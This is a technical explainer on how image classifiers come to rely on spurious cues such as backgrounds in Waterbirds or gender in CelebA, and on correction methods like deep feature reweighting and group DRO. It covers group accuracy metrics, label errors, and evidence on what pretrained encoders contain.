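# Correcting spurious reliance in image models with small targeted human annotation

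## What a spurious cue is and how reliance on it is measured

An image classifier learns from labelled pictures to assign each new picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Ordinary training gives it no information about which part of a picture makes the label right. If most photographs of cows show grass, green pixels predict "cow" nearly as well as the animal does, so a classifier can score well by detecting grass. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that several research communities study this fault under different names. The name "Clever Hans" comes from a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. One family of correction methods starts with a model that already has the fault and uses a small amount of human input to remove it.

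Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the usual test case, the Waterbirds dataset. They took photographs from Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a collection covering 200 species, cut each bird out along its outline and pasted it onto a new scene. The water scenes show ocean or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. The classifier decides whether the bird is a waterbird (a seabird such as a gull or puffin, or a waterfowl such as a mallard) or a landbird. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, while the rest have the opposite background.

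The background here is the spurious cue, a property of the image that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. The bird is the core feature, the property that determines the label. A group is the set of images that share both a class and a cue value, so two classes and two backgrounds give four groups. A minority group is one that is rare in training because its images break the usual pairing of class and cue.

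| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water (minority) | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land (minority) | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |

The training counts follow LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, and the test counts follow *Mind the GAP* (2024). *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives the same four training numbers but assigns them to the wrong groups. Land backgrounds are a stronger cue than water backgrounds. Of the training images with a land background, 98.4% show a landbird, while 85.2% of those with a water background show a waterbird. The background is therefore more misleading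 for a waterbird on land, such as a gull in a forest, than for a landbird on water, and only 56 training images show a waterbird on land.

Most experiments on Waterbirds use a ResNet-50, a common image network with fifty layers. All layers before the last one form the encoder, which turns an image into a vector of features $z$. The last layer then computes a score for each class $c$ as a weighted sum, $w_c \cdot z + b_c$, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. If some features respond to water and the last layer gives them a large weight for "waterbird", a lake in the background raises the waterbird score whatever the bird is. Deep feature reweighting, one of the main correction methods, refits only this last layer, using a small set with equal numbers of images from every group.

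Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation or ERM, chooses the network's weights to minimise the average loss over all $n$ training examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's output for image $x_i$, $y_i$ is the correct label and $\ell$ measures how wrong the output is. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of this average. One might expect the model simply to sacrifice them, but Sagawa and colleagues found something less obvious. Their ResNet-50, trained until it stopped improving, classified every training image correctly, those 56 included. On new images it was right for only 60.0% of the worst group. The network had fitted the few exceptions without acquiring a rule that carried over to other birds of the same kind. So training accuracy does not expose the fault, even when one breaks it down by group.

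### Accuracy by group

Let $a_g$ be a model's accuracy on group $g$, $n_g$ the number of images in that group and $m$ the number of groups. Three summaries of the same model are in use:

- Overall accuracy is $\sum_g (n_g/n)\, a_g$, the share of all images that the model gets right. Large groups dominate it.
- Average group accuracy is $\frac{1}{m}\sum_g a_g$, the plain mean of the group accuracies, whatever the groups' sizes.
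- Worst-group accuracy is $\min_g a_g$, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

A classifier that ignores the bird and predicts "waterbird" whenever it detects water would correctly label all 3,498 landbirds on land and all 1,057 waterbirds on water in the Waterbirds training set, or 4,555 of 4,795 images (95.0%). It would mislabel all 240 minority images. Its average group accuracy would be 50%, and its worst-group accuracy would be 0%.

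Sagawa and colleagues guarded against this by giving each class equal numbers of land and water backgrounds in the validation and test images, so the background doesn't help predict the class there. The background-only classifier would get exactly half of the test set right. They could balance the backgrounds because they made the images themselves, whereas researchers who use photographs of real situations can't produce more examples of the rare group on demand.

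CelebA, the other dataset that recurs in this literature, shows the difference. It consists of celebrity portraits, and the task is to tell whether the person is blond. The spurious cue is gender, as recorded in the dataset's "male" attribute. Of the 162,770 training images, 71,629 show women who are not blond, 66,874 show men who are not blond, 22,880 show blond women, and only 1,387 (0.85%) show blond men. A model that misclassified every blond man and made no other mistake would have an overall accuracy of 99.1% and an average group accuracy of 75%. Average group accuracy therefore reveals the problem far better than overall accuracy, but it can still be fairly high when the model fails completely on one group. Delzer and Bender nevertheless prefer it as their main measure because it makes no assumption about which group matters most.

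Worst-group accuracy is also noisy when the worst group is small. The CelebA test set contains only 180 blond men. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, standard training scored 94.8% on average but 41.1% on this group, classifying 74 of the 180 men correctly. Sampling error alone could shift that figure by about seven percentage points either way, so small differences between methods on CelebA deserve little weight. Delzer and Bender add that the dataset's attribute labels are known to be inconsistent and sometimes wrong.

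The starting point also moves a great deal with the details of training. Sagawa and colleagues trained the same network on Waterbirds by standard training in several ways:

| Standard training on Waterbirds | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, trained to convergence | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Stopped after one pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% |

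Average accuracy varies by less than four points, while worst-group accuracy varies by more than fifty. An improvement "over standard training" therefore means little unless both models were trained with the same recipe. The average in the table above weights each group's accuracy by its share of the *training* set, which makes it similar to overall accuracy, and some later papers follow the same convention. Average group accuracy gives every group equal weight and will usually be much lower for an uncorrected model.

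### Why images from the same source hide the problem

Researchers normally test a classifier on images set aside from the collection they used to train it. If a cue accompanies the label throughout the collection, it also does so in the test images, so relying on it still improves the score. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the images were positive, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random positive image above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third system, in Indiana. A rule that ignored the X-ray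 and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached 0.861 on the two-hospital test set. The network's AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, so a good part of the joint figure probably came from telling the hospitals apart.

An experiment in the same study strongly supports that reading. Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 images there were positive, but the internal AUC clearly rose while the model got worse at detecting pneumonia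 elsewhere.

Kirichenko and colleagues, among others, cite the study by Zech and colleagues as evidence that the model relied on metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image. However, the heatmap showing the token comes from a separate network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise the hospital. That network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images, and it could do so without the token. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so painting over the token would have left most of the cue in place.

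Later work on COVID-19 found much the same pattern. The models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* did well on held-out X-rays from their own source but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from elsewhere. Restricting the training data to hospitals in a single region did not help. According to *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, such failures often go unnoticed because developers tend to test on images from the population they trained on. Testing on images from an outside source can reveal them. Reporting accuracy for each known group can too, but only if someone has already identified the cue.

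### Wrong labels in Waterbirds

Waterbirds has faults that affect the scores. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found that some landbird species were labelled "waterbird", and that some background photographs already contained birds, so one image could show both kinds. After they repaired both faults, standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, compared with the 60.0% published by Sagawa and colleagues. Some of that gap may come from differences in the training recipe, since the baseline's accuracy varies considerably with it.

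*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) identifies three landbird species mislabeled as waterbirds: the western wood-pewee, the eastern towhee and the western meadowlark. The test set has 5,794 images of 200 species, or about 29 per species, so about 87 of its 1,284 "waterbirds" are really landbirds. That is close to 7%, and half of them are shown on land, in the group that usually determines the worst-group score. A model that classified every bird correctly would therefore score only about 93% on that group. The same paper reports results for group DRO, a method that trains on the worst group's loss instead of the average and needs a group label for every training image. Its worst-group accuracy was 90.6% with the original labels and 94.1% with the corrected ones.

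*Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) estimates that about 4% of CUB's own species labels are wrong, but these errors affect Waterbirds only where they confuse a landbird with a waterbird. Many researchers, including LaBonte and colleagues, knowingly use the uncorrected version of Waterbirds so that their results stay comparable with older ones. A class list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still makes the mistake of marking all three species as water birds. When methods score above 90% on the original labels, a difference of a point or two is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

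### What the correction methods ask of people

The methods require different kinds of human input, and one unit of input can range from a glance to several minutes of drawing.

| Kind of input | What one unit asks of a person |
|---|---|
| Group label | Look at one image and record its class and the value of the cue, for instance "waterbird, on land" |
| Box or mask | Mark on one image which regions are relevant or irrelevant to the label |
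| Verdict on a heatmap | Look at an attribution map, which scores how much each part of the image contributed to the output, and answer yes or no: is the highlighted part a proper reason for the label? |
| Verdict on a generated image | Look at an image that software has altered until the model changed its answer, and judge which class it really shows |
| Sentence about the cue | Name the cue in words, once for the whole dataset |

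The number of annotated units is a poor measure of effort unless one also considers what the annotator has to know. Group labels and sentences require someone who already knows what the cue is. Judging a generated image only requires recognising the class, though in medicine that may take a specialist. Masks suit a cue that occupies its own part of the image, such as a forest behind a gull. They are of little use for CelebA, where the signs of gender are spread over the same face and hair that the model has to use.

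Some annotation also goes uncounted when researchers choose a method's settings. Nearly every method has settings, and researchers often choose them by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires group labels to measure. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong, and it uses no group labels in training. In the CelebA results listed by Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, its worst-group accuracy was 81.1% when group labels guided the choice of settings and 40.6% when they did not.

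## Whether the pretrained network already holds the right features

A few hundred labelled images are rarely enough to teach a network what a waterbird looks like. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-50 already trained in the standard way on Waterbirds. They reset some or all of its layers and retrained them on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. Worst-group accuracy was 93.1% after retraining the last layer, 90.7% after retraining the last block of layers, and 35.6% after retraining the entire network from scratch. On CelebA, the corresponding figures were 88.3%, 83.0% and 77.8%. A small annotated set therefore works mainly by changing how the classifier weighs features the network already has, and it can only succeed if the encoder responds to the bird as well as to the water.

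### Removing the background

Kirichenko and colleagues investigated whether the pretrained network already holds the right features by training four ResNet-50 models, each starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of labelled photographs. They tested each model on normal Waterbirds images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, normal images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
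|---|---|---|
| Background unrelated to the bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% of images | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 100% of images | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

With a 100% correlation, the training set contained no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water. The model trained on it scored 38.4% on normal images but about 94% when the background was removed, almost as high as a model trained only on grey images. The grey-image model could not have learned a link between birds and backgrounds, yet it scored only 75.2% on normal images, so an unfamiliar, cluttered background lowers accuracy even when the model has never used it as a cue.

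The same pattern appears when the roles are swapped. When the task was to name the background and the bird served as the cue, a model trained at 100% correlation scored 36.1% on normal images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds. The network used whichever extra cue was correlated with the training labels, whether that was the background or the bird.

Blanking out the cue is still an imperfect test of what the encoder holds, because the model also responds to the blank area. If its response to grey happens to favour "landbird", it will misclassify waterbirds that its encoder represents well, and the test will underestimate the encoder. The test can also overestimate the encoder, which might respond properly to a gull on grey but not to a gull surrounded by forest. A useful correction has to work on images with forests in them.

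Decoding avoids both problems. It uses deep feature reweighting as a measurement. One refits the linear last layer on a group-balanced set of normal images that show both bird and background. The background does not predict the label in that set, so the classifier can beat guessing only by using information about the bird. Its worst-group accuracy on new images then measures how much of that information a weighted sum of the features can extract.

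Kirichenko and colleagues ran it on models whose first round of training had included no minority images at all. Refitting the last layer on a balanced set raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA. They also found a likely reason why so simple a repair works on Waterbirds. The model's class score $s$ for a full image is close to the sum of its scores for the two parts shown separately:

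$$s(\text{bird on background}) \approx s(\text{bird}) + s(\text{background})$$

If the encoder keeps the two contributions apart in this way, a new last layer can shrink the second and leave the first alone.

### How much of this comes from ImageNet

The network may get most of its bird features from pretraining rather than from Waterbirds. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted only the last layer of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on the balanced set, without training the encoder on Waterbirds. The network reached 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when the encoder was also trained on Waterbirds. A larger network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, an extended version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, reached 94.0% without that training and 94.3% with it. Many of the bird types in Waterbirds are classes in ImageNet-22k,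 so Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning.

The pattern reverses when training starts from random weights. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues found that refitting the last layer of such a network raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, which is probably too few to train a good encoder. On CelebA, which has more than 160,000, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%. CelebA is therefore the better evidence that standard training itself produces core features, even though the finished classifier neglects them.

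Izmailov and colleagues also tested whether group labels on the entire training set produced a better encoder. Group DRO, which needs such labels, scored 90.6% on Waterbirds, against 68.8% for standard training. When they refitted the last layer of both models on the same balanced data, group DRO scored 90.0% and standard training 91.1%. Across six image and text datasets, no method of this kind beat standard training by more than one or two points once the last layers were refitted. The thousands of extra labels had improved the last layer, which can also be done with a few hundred labels.

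### Stacked images and simplicity bias

Neural networks tend to learn the easiest predictive feature first and may neglect a harder one that predicts equally well. This tendency, called simplicity bias, is the main reason to doubt that networks always learn the core features. Kirichenko and colleagues examined it with Dominoes, artificial images that each stack two small pictures. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half, which determines the label, shows a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, or a photograph of a car or a truck. The top half agrees with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. They trained a ResNet-20 from random weights, without ImageNet pretraining.

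At 95% and 99% agreement, refitting the last layer brought accuracy close to that of a model trained on the bottom halves alone, for all three kinds of picture. At 100% agreement, the original models scored 0% on their worst group. Refitting still recovered high accuracy for the digits and clothing but fell well short for cars and trucks, where the two halves differ most in difficulty.

A further check weakens part of that result. Kirichenko and colleagues trained encoders on the top halves alone, which taught them only to tell 0 from 1, and then fitted a last layer to read the bottom halves. These encoders scored 92.5% on digits, 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on vehicles. Encoders trained on full images at 100% agreement did clearly better on digits (99%) but about the same on clothing and vehicles. The high clothing score therefore doesn't show that the network learned anything about clothing,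 since features for telling 0 from 1 work just as well. Below 100% agreement, encoders trained on full images did better than those trained on top halves in every case.

The difference between 99% and 100% has some theoretical support. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a two-layer network whose inputs are lists of $d$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, so neither predicts it alone. The third value is the cue, which equals the label except in a minority of examples. They proved that the network learns the third value first, and exponentially fast. Once it classifies the majority by a wide margin, those examples contribute little to further learning, and the harder rule stays suppressed. As $d$ grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority,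 even with enough data to learn the harder rule if the cue were absent.

The proof requires the minority's share to shrink towards zero faster than $1/\log d$. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, which suggests instead that the network eventually learns the harder rule too, without forgetting the cue. This is consistent with the Dominoes results, where exceptions in 1% of the images were enough to make cars and trucks decodable.

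Simplicity bias can also arise in the last layer when the encoder is fine. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, studied last layers fitted with the usual penalty on large weights. Suppose one rescales the features so that every direction has the same variance. In those coordinates the ordinary fit minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i\, v\cdot z_i}\right)+\tau\sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

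where $z_i$ is the rescaled feature vector of image $i$, $y_i$ is its label ($+1$ or $-1$), $v_j$ is the weight on direction $j$, $\lambda_j$ is the variance that direction had before rescaling, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by $\lambda_j$ makes it expensive to use a direction along which the features vary little. If the background causes more variation than the bird does, the fit will lean on the background.

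Whitening first rescales the feature directions, then penalises them all equally. On Waterbirds it raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points without group labels or changes to the encoder, so the features already contained the information needed for that gain. The method assumes that the spurious cue lies along the high-variance directions, which will not always be true. On a text benchmark, Holstege and colleagues found no reliable gain.

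### Whether the last layer is enough

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in their dataset have a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones do. They created the missing group by adding patches to 60 malignant images for refitting and 479 for testing. The balanced refitting set had 240 images.

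| Group | Standard training | After refitting the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, added patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report a gain from 64.4% to 85.8% for the group that did worst before the correction. Benign lesions without a patch do worst after the correction, so the worst-group gain by the usual definition is smaller, from 64.4% to 77.7%.

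It is also unclear how much of the change has to do with patches. The training set had about 7.5 benign images for every malignant one, while the refitting set had equal numbers. That alone would make the classifier more likely to answer "malignant", which helps accuracy on both malignant groups and hurts it on the benign ones. The classifier from standard training did no worse on malignant lesions with an added patch than on those without, so the added patches are unlikely to have pushed it towards "benign". After refitting, malignant lesions with a patch became the easiest group. The new last layer may have learned to tell added patches from real ones, which would be a new spurious cue.

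Le and colleagues' stronger objection comes from heatmaps of where individual features respond in the image. Some features responded to the patch, others to the lesion, and mixed features responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one. Refitting gave zero weight to many patch features but kept some of the mixed ones.

Whether a mixed feature does harm depends on how it combines the lesion and the patch. If it adds a response to each, the last layer can subtract a feature that responds only to the patch, leaving the response to the lesion. If it instead switches from the lesion to the patch when the patch appears, no weighted sum with a patch feature can recover the lesion response. Le and colleagues show only a few example images and warn that the heatmaps may be inaccurate. They also found that refitting set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero on the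 skin images and 65% on Waterbirds. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the recipe they followed includes a penalty that drives weights to exactly zero and will discard a useful feature if another one duplicates it.

In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) addressed the possibility that a network computes a useful feature in an early layer but drops it before the last one. They joined the features of all layers of a ResNet-50 into one vector, fitted a linear classifier to it on group-balanced data, kept the features with the largest weights, and trained a final classifier on those.

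| Dataset | Last-layer features | Features from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3% | 69.7% |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% | 90.9% |

These are worst-group accuracies averaged over five runs. The gain on HAM10000 is about the size of the variation between runs. The gain on CelebA is clearer in this experiment, but Kirichenko and colleagues had already reported 88.3% from the last layer alone, so a better-tuned baseline might close most of the gap. Accuracy on Waterbirds fell. Most of the features the procedure selected came from the later layers. Some useful information is probably lost as it passes through the network, but the loss is small in these three datasets.

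### Encoders pretrained without class labels

Simplicity bias is a reason to expect better features from encoders that learn without class labels. A network trained to predict a label gains little from a second feature once the first one suffices. Self-supervised training usually teaches a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image, such as two crops. An autoencoder learns to compress an image and rebuild it. Both kinds of training encourage the network, to some degree, to represent everything in the picture.

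Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) compared the approaches in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* by training each encoder on the spuriously correlated images and then refitting the last layer on a small set without the correlation. The results below are for a perfect correlation.

| Task | Supervised | Self-supervised | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car or plane, with a digit as the cue | 51.5% | 86.1% | 79.9% |
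| Shape of a figure, with colour as the cue | 44.0% | 82.7% | 52.5% |
| Tumour in a tissue scan, with the hospital as the cue | 73.4% | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| Land use in a satellite image, with the region as the cue (worst region) | 25.7% | 26.9% | 18.3% |

The first task closely resembles the Dominoes case in which decoding fell short, but here the self-supervised encoders retained information about the harder half of the image. This was not enough to correct the classifier, since they too scored only about 51% when the last layer was fitted on the correlated data. Their advantage also shrinks with realistic images and weaker correlations. On the original satellite data, with no artificially added correlation, supervised training scored higher, at 35.6% compared with 29.6%.

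*Views Can Be Deceiving* (2024) reports that, after pretraining on datasets with spurious correlations, features from a supervised model predicted the core feature better than features from SimCLR and SimSiam. This conflicts with the findings of Shi and colleagues, whose self-supervised methods included both. The strength of the correlation may explain some of the disagreement, because in the coloured-shapes task self-supervised features did better than supervised ones only when the correlation was perfect.

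Most users, however, download an encoder already pretrained on a large general collection. Izmailov and colleagues compared ResNet-50 encoders pretrained on ImageNet with and without its labels, then trained each on the target data and refitted the last layer. On Waterbirds the supervised encoder reached 94%, three self-supervised ones (DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins) reached 85% to 89%, and one that started from random weights reached 56%. On CelebA the four pretrained encoders all reached 87% to 89%. ImageNet's labels include many birds, which may account for the supervised encoder's lead on Waterbirds.

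Newer self-supervised encoders look stronger. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports that fine-tuning alone lets DINOv2, a successor of DINO, beat earlier robustness methods on Waterbirds, while the same architecture with ordinary ImageNet pretraining does not. Yet on the harder task of naming all 200 bird species, DINOv2's accuracy fell from 91.6% on familiar backgrounds to 68.4% on unfamiliar ones. *DINOv3* (2025) reports further gains over DINOv2 with a linear classifier, including 13 points on ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Those benchmarks measure accuracy on unusual images, which is related to reliance on a cue, but they don't measure accuracy by group.

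Image-text encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP 2 learn by matching pictures to their captions, which often mention the setting. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) used both models to classify Waterbirds images from text descriptions alone. Worst-group accuracy was 51.3% for CLIP and 50.9% for SigLIP 2, compared with average accuracy of 74.5% and 72.4%. Neither model was trained on the dataset's artificial pairing of birds and backgrounds, so their errors on the worst group probably reflect associations from pretraining.

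Zaazou and Thomas then measured how the encoders combine an object with its background. They took the feature vectors of an object alone ($v_a$), a background alone ($v_b$) and the two combined in one image ($v_{a,b}$), and computed

$$S=\frac{v_{a,b}\cdot(v_a+v_b)}{\lVert v_{a,b}\rVert\,\lVert v_a+v_b\rVert}$$

An $S$ of 1 means that the combined image's vector points in the same direction as the sum. Over 300,000 combinations, and with encoders of the same or very similar architecture, the mean was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP, 0.72 to 0.75 for supervised encoders and 0.66 for DINOv2. Zaazou and Thomas conclude that the background remains strongly encoded in the image-text models. That is bad for an uncorrected classifier, but it should make correction easier, because a linear layer can remove a part that was simply added. The comparison between encoders is less secure because, as Zaazou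 and Thomas note, image-text models place all natural images within a narrow cone of directions, which would raise $S$ even for unrelated pictures.

Other cues may be harder to spot than a background. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) is about vision encoders that pick up which camera took a photograph, something an annotator would not normally think to label.

Zaazou and Thomas also used the additive structure to design a repair. They pasted each object onto many random backgrounds and averaged the resulting feature vectors, which preserves the object's contribution and evens out the background's. They then retrained the encoder to produce that average vector for the object on any background. With a last layer trained on a version of Waterbirds in which background and class were 100% correlated, worst-group accuracy exceeded 90%, and about 50 outlined objects were enough to get near the best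 result. In a control experiment, they replaced the averages with one arbitrary target vector per class. The encoder still learned to ignore backgrounds, scoring 90.2% on the artificial images, but worst-group accuracy on real photographs fell to as little as 11.7%. Training on random backgrounds could therefore suppress the background cue, but features that worked on real photographs had to come from the original pretraining.

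## Retraining the last layer on a small group-balanced set

If the encoder already responds to the bird, the repair only has to change how much the last layer counts the bird and the background. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed in 2022, does this with a small set of images whose groups are known:

1. Train the whole network in the standard way. This step needs class labels but no group labels.
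2. Hold out images that the network did not train on, and record the group of each one. In the benchmarks, the validation set plays this role.
3. Pass each held-out image through the frozen encoder once and store its feature vector, which has 2,048 numbers for a ResNet-50.
4. Keep every image of the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups. This is the reweighting set.
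5. Throw away the old last layer and fit a new one to the stored features by logistic regression, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (an L1 penalty).
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with ten random draws and average the ten sets of weights.

Written out as in *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization* (2026), which applies DFR to graphs, the fit on the $r$-th balanced set $\hat{D}_r$ and the final weights are

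$$\big(W^{(r)},b^{(r)}\big)=\arg\min_{W,b}\sum_{(z,y)\in\hat{D}_r}\ell(Wz+b,\,y)+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_1,\qquad W_{\text{DFR}}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{r=1}^{10}W^{(r)}$$

Here $z$ is an image's feature vector, $y$ its class, $\ell$ the logistic loss and $\lVert W\rVert_1$ the sum of the absolute values of all weights. The offsets $b^{(r)}$ are averaged in the same way. The penalty strength $\lambda$ is the only setting to choose. To choose it, Kirichenko and colleagues split the validation set in two and fitted the layer on one half with seven different strengths. They kept the strength with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, then refitted the layer on the whole validation set.

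### Why balancing removes the cue's weight

Suppose the two classes are equally common and the encoder supplies only two features, a core feature $c$ and a cue $s$. Each is $+1$ when it points to "waterbird" and $-1$ when it points to "landbird". The core feature is right for 90% of images and the cue for 95%, and within each class their errors are independent. The best weight for each feature is then its log-odds of being right:

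$$\text{score}=c\,\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10}+s\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}=2.20\,c+2.94\,s$$

The classifier predicts "waterbird" when the score is positive. When the two features disagree, the cue determines the sign of the score, so the prediction always matches the cue. The classifier therefore gets every majority image right and every minority image wrong, for an overall accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

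In a group-balanced set, the cue agrees with the label half the time, so its weight becomes $\ln(0.5/0.5)=0$. The core feature still matches the label 90% of the time in each group, so it keeps its weight of 2.20. Accuracy is now 90% in every group. On images with the original mix of groups, overall accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, which doubles the number of errors. A better fit could not avoid that loss, because following the cue was the most accurate rule for that mix.

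The jump from 0% to 90% is so large because both features are all-or-nothing. In real photographs, the strength of the evidence varies. A clear view of a gull might add 5 to the score and a half-hidden one only 1, so the background overturns only the weaker cases. In the Waterbirds training set, the odds on a land background are 62 to 1 for "landbird", a log-odds of 4.1 that the evidence from a waterbird's appearance has to outweigh. A landbird on water has to outweigh a log-odds of only 1.7 for "waterbird". Both figures partly reflect that landbirds are more common overall, and group balancing removes this imbalance as well as the link between background and label.

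### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, mean | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

DFR raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA, but it lowered mean accuracy by about four points on each. The mean weights each group by its share of the training set. On images with that mix of groups, the error rate tripled on Waterbirds, from 1.9% to 5.8%, and nearly doubled on CelebA, from 4.7% to 8.7%. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the classifier will be used on images from the rare groups and how much its mistakes on them matter.

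The differences between DFR and group DRO are small. On CelebA, the 0.6-point difference amounts to about one of the 180 blond men in the test set. Some Waterbirds labels are wrong, so even a perfect bird classifier would score about 93% on waterbirds on land, and both methods are close to that.

The settings used in the first round of training also affect worst-group accuracy much less after DFR than before it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the Waterbirds network with eight combinations of settings. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before DFR and from 88.0% to 93.1% after it, with the model that started at 24.1% reaching 88.0%.

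### Group DRO and its need for labels

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) is the standard comparison because it attacks worst-group error directly while training the whole network. In the form Sagawa and colleagues gave it, group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

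where $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights and $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. The algorithm keeps an importance $q_g$ for each group. At each step it draws an image from a randomly chosen group, multiplies that group's importance by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the image and $\eta$ a step size, and rescales all the importances so that they sum to one. It then updates the network with a step proportional to $q_g$. Groups with high losses gain importance, so the network spends more of its training on them.

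On its own, this objective did little because a ResNet-50 can fit every training image, after which the loss is close to zero in all groups and the worst group provides no further training signal. With the usual settings, group DRO scored 76.9% on the worst group of Waterbirds and 41.1% on that of CelebA, where it did no better than standard training. Sagawa and colleagues raised these scores to 84.6% and 86.7% by penalizing large weights much more strongly, which kept the network from fitting its training set perfectly.

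They also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g is the number of training images in the group, because training loss understates the loss on new images more for small groups. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%. The figures in the table above come from a wider search over settings.

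Group DRO requires a group label on every training image (4,795 for Waterbirds and 162,770 for CelebA) and on the validation images used to choose the settings. DFR needs group labels only on the validation images. It also trains the network once, whereas group DRO retrains it for every combination of settings.

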